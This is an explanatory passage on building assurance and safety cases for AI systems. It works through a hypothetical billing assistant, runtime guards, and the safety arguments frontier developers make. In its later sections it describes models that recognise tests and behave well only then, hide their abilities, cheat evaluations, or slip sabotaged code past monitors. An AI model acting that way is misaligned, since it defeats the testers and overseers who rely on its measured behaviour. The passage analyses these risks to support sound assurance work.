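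The remaining source is experience with earlier models. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues develop this idea for conventional software in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, using the operating records of previous similar systems. Suppose the records of eight earlier versions of the billing assistant contain no disclosure of one customer's details to another. An assessor who counts all eight as good, treats the ninth as another draw from the same population, and starts with a uniform prior for the share of good versions would set θ at 9/10. But a version with no recorded disclosure may still be capable of one. The ninth version also may not belong to the same population. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared in GPT-5.1, so the records of earlier models would not have revealed it.

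Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) restrict claims of perfection to systems simple enough to be "possibly perfect", meaning that they might never fail in a particular environment. A large language model is not that simple, but θ can still be high if the claim is narrow enough. For example, if the billing assistant has no access to card numbers, an assessor can be almost certain that the assistant will never look one up and reveal it. The assessor's belief is based on the permissions around the model, which an ordinary engineer can check.

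### Setting out the argument

An assurance case combines such grounds in a form that other people can examine. It starts with a claim about the system in a stated use, divides it into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. A safety case is an assurance case for a claim about safety. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend separating what was measured from the conclusion it is meant to support. For the billing assistant, the measured claim might be that reviewers read 119 randomly chosen disputes and found no serious failure, while the useful claim is that fewer than 2.5 per cent of future disputes will end in one.

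Inferring the second claim from the first requires further claims about the customers, the independence of the disputes, the reviewers and the version in use. Each of these needs its own evidence, which more test results of the same kind often cannot provide.

Reviewers can attach doubts, which Bloomfield and Rushby call defeaters, to any part of the case. One defeater might be that the reviewers checked the assistant's answers against an outdated price list. The company would have to refute this or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also want assessors to ask whether the evidence fits the opposite claim equally well. For example, a model that behaves badly elsewhere may be just as likely as a well-behaved one to do well in a test it recognises.

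Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, show how measurements of a learned part can fit into such a case. In their example, an unmanned aircraft taxis along a runway. A neural network with more than two million parameters estimates from wing-camera images how far the nose wheel is from the centreline, and conventional software then steers. Asaadi and colleagues treat the network as a sensor and estimate the probability distribution of its error. That distribution helps support a claim about the whole aircraft, such as that it stays within a permitted distance of the line. The task suits this treatment because the correct answer is a single measurable number, which is not true of tasks like answering a customer's complaint.

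An assurance case can look thorough and still be wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of such cases. Diagramming the claims helps a reviewer find those that lack evidence, but it does not strengthen the evidence.

### A guard around the learned part

Engineers can avoid much of the problem by relying less on the learned part. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, which are simpler components that check the learned part's behaviour while it runs and intervene when necessary. Suppose an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can detect when it is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Engineers can then make a strong case for the aircraft's safety without understanding the neural network that flies it.

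Nuclear plants use several layers of this kind. The ordinary control system runs the reactor, a second system intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if it exceeds them. The safety case depends mainly on the third system. The second reduces how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown, which is disruptive and expensive.

Suppose the company lets the billing assistant issue refunds, and the assistant proposes an improper one in one conversation in 1,000. A short conventional program checks each proposal against the charges on the account and blocks 999 of every 1,000 improper refunds. Customers would then receive an improper refund in about one conversation in a million. Showing this by testing the whole service would take about 3 million conversations without a failure, whereas testing the two parts separately would take a few thousand trials each.

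But those trials must include the kinds of improper proposals the guard will face in use, and a retrained assistant may make different ones. Suppose also that in a tenth of the improper cases, a customer has told a false story about a genuine charge. The program finds the charge and approves the refund every time. The overall failure rate is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than the first calculation suggested. The program does exactly what its developers specified, but they did not think of customers who lie.

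Guards for cars are harder to build because they too have to recognise what is on the road. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on those classifications would have made the same error. A simple emergency brake with its own radar avoids this, but it covers fewer dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which such brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

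A second learned system with different sensors and training data can cover more situations, but multiplying the two systems' failure rates would be a mistake because their failures may not be independent, as is also true of separately written programs. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a second system as a way to reduce how often the simple backup is needed, but they base the main safety claim on the backup.

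### When nobody can say what to check

A guard is most useful when checking an answer is easier than producing one. A conventional program can verify that a timetable has no clashes, regardless of who or what wrote it. Bloomfield and Rushby extend this to plans, computer code and physical designs, provided reliable analysis tools exist. The tools may be unable to handle a sufficiently original design.

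Open-ended work may offer nothing definite to check. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) describe general-purpose agents that write software, conduct research and handle correspondence, and concede that correctness in such work is hard to specify or check. For example, a model that rewrites an essay may be helping someone learning English or someone who wants to pass off another person's work as their own. The text can be identical in both cases, so a guard that reads only the text cannot distinguish them.

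Companies can use a second language model as the guard, and it may catch many failures. But the assessor then has to establish that model's reliability, which raises the same difficulties as before. Rules that developers train into the main model provide even less independent protection, because a misunderstanding that causes a bad answer can also stop the model from applying the rule. A human reviewer at least differs from the model, but people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. Reviewers can also be wrong, as when a Waymo car passed a school bus after a remote worker gave it the wrong answer.

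Bloomfield and Rushby distrust language models partly because they think these systems have no real model of the world. That view is hard to reconcile with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who replaced a model's internal pattern for Texas and found that its answer changed as they had predicted. But Bloomfield and Rushby's case for guards requires only the weaker premise that nobody understands these models well enough to predict their serious failures.

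In practice, a company can make some of the consequences of a system's work checkable even if the work itself is not. For example, it may be unable to specify what good financial advice is, but it can limit how much money an agent may move and require a person to approve larger transfers. These controls support a claim about the size of possible losses, but the company still has to rely on operational testing to judge the quality of the advice.

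### Safety arguments for frontier models

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have adopted some of this vocabulary. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) re-examines the foundations of safety cases for such models. Much of what developers publish has a different purpose. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks under Californian and European law. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around human oversight. Such a description resembles the evidence of production excellence at Sizewell B, and on its own it is weak evidence about any particular model.

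In 2024 Clymer and colleagues distinguished several arguments a developer might make. Three use measured behaviour directly, and each depends on something the measurement cannot establish.

| Argument | What testers measure | What needs other grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unable to cause the harm | How often it succeeds at dangerous tasks | That testers drew out its full ability and chose the right tasks |
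| Safeguards would stop it | How many staged attempts they catch | That real attempts will resemble the staged ones |
| The model would not try | How often it misbehaves in tests and in use | That it behaves the same way unobserved and with new opportunities |

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates the first argument. METR relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities when cheating made its measurements unreliable. The trend is evidence about other models, so using it assumes that GPT-5.6 Sol did not depart sharply from it.

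The second argument relies on the safeguards to catch harmful actions by the model. Testers might instruct a model to hide a harmful change in code and count how often a monitor notices. If the monitor catches 95 of 100 attempts, the developer has measured its performance against those attempts. An assessor who wants to apply the figure to a later model must argue that the later model would be no better at hiding such changes.

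The third argument depends most on whether models recognise tests. Suppose that an assessor is 90 per cent sure a model has no tendency to sabotage its users' work, and the model then completes 10,000 test tasks without doing so. If it recognised none of the tests, the worst-case chance of sabotage in the next 10,000 real tasks is 2.6 per cent. If it recognised 99 per cent of them and would always behave well on those, the clean record is equivalent to only about 100 tests, and the worst case is 9.5 per cent, barely below the 10 per cent the assessor started with.

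Anthropic addressed this weakness by suppressing the internal patterns associated with recognising tests in Claude Opus 4.6. The result is still a measurement of behaviour, but its relevance depends on whether the researchers found the right patterns. OpenAI's researchers instead had new models continue real conversations. Their forecasts depend less on interpreting the model's internals and more on the assumption that future conversations will offer similar opportunities to misbehave.

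Developers can also combine arguments. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which it judged very low but not completely negligible. It was moderately confident both that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Serious sabotage would require both judgements to be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor gave each a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of both would be 4 per cent. But the errors may be linked, because a model with dangerous goals might also have hidden its abilities during the tests. In the worst case, the two errors always occur together and the chance of both is 20 per cent. The difference between 4 and 20 per cent depends entirely on how closely the errors are linked, which neither set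 of tests can establish.

In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby criticised developers' frameworks for relying on weak tests and adjustments to the model without mentioning external guards. They also pointed out that the developer of a general-purpose model usually does not know where people will use it, and so cannot identify all the hazards. The company with the billing assistant knows its customers, the permissions it has granted and the consequences of a wrong answer, so it is better placed to complete the safety case. However, the developer needs to tell the company which version of the model it is using, how that version was tested and when it will change.
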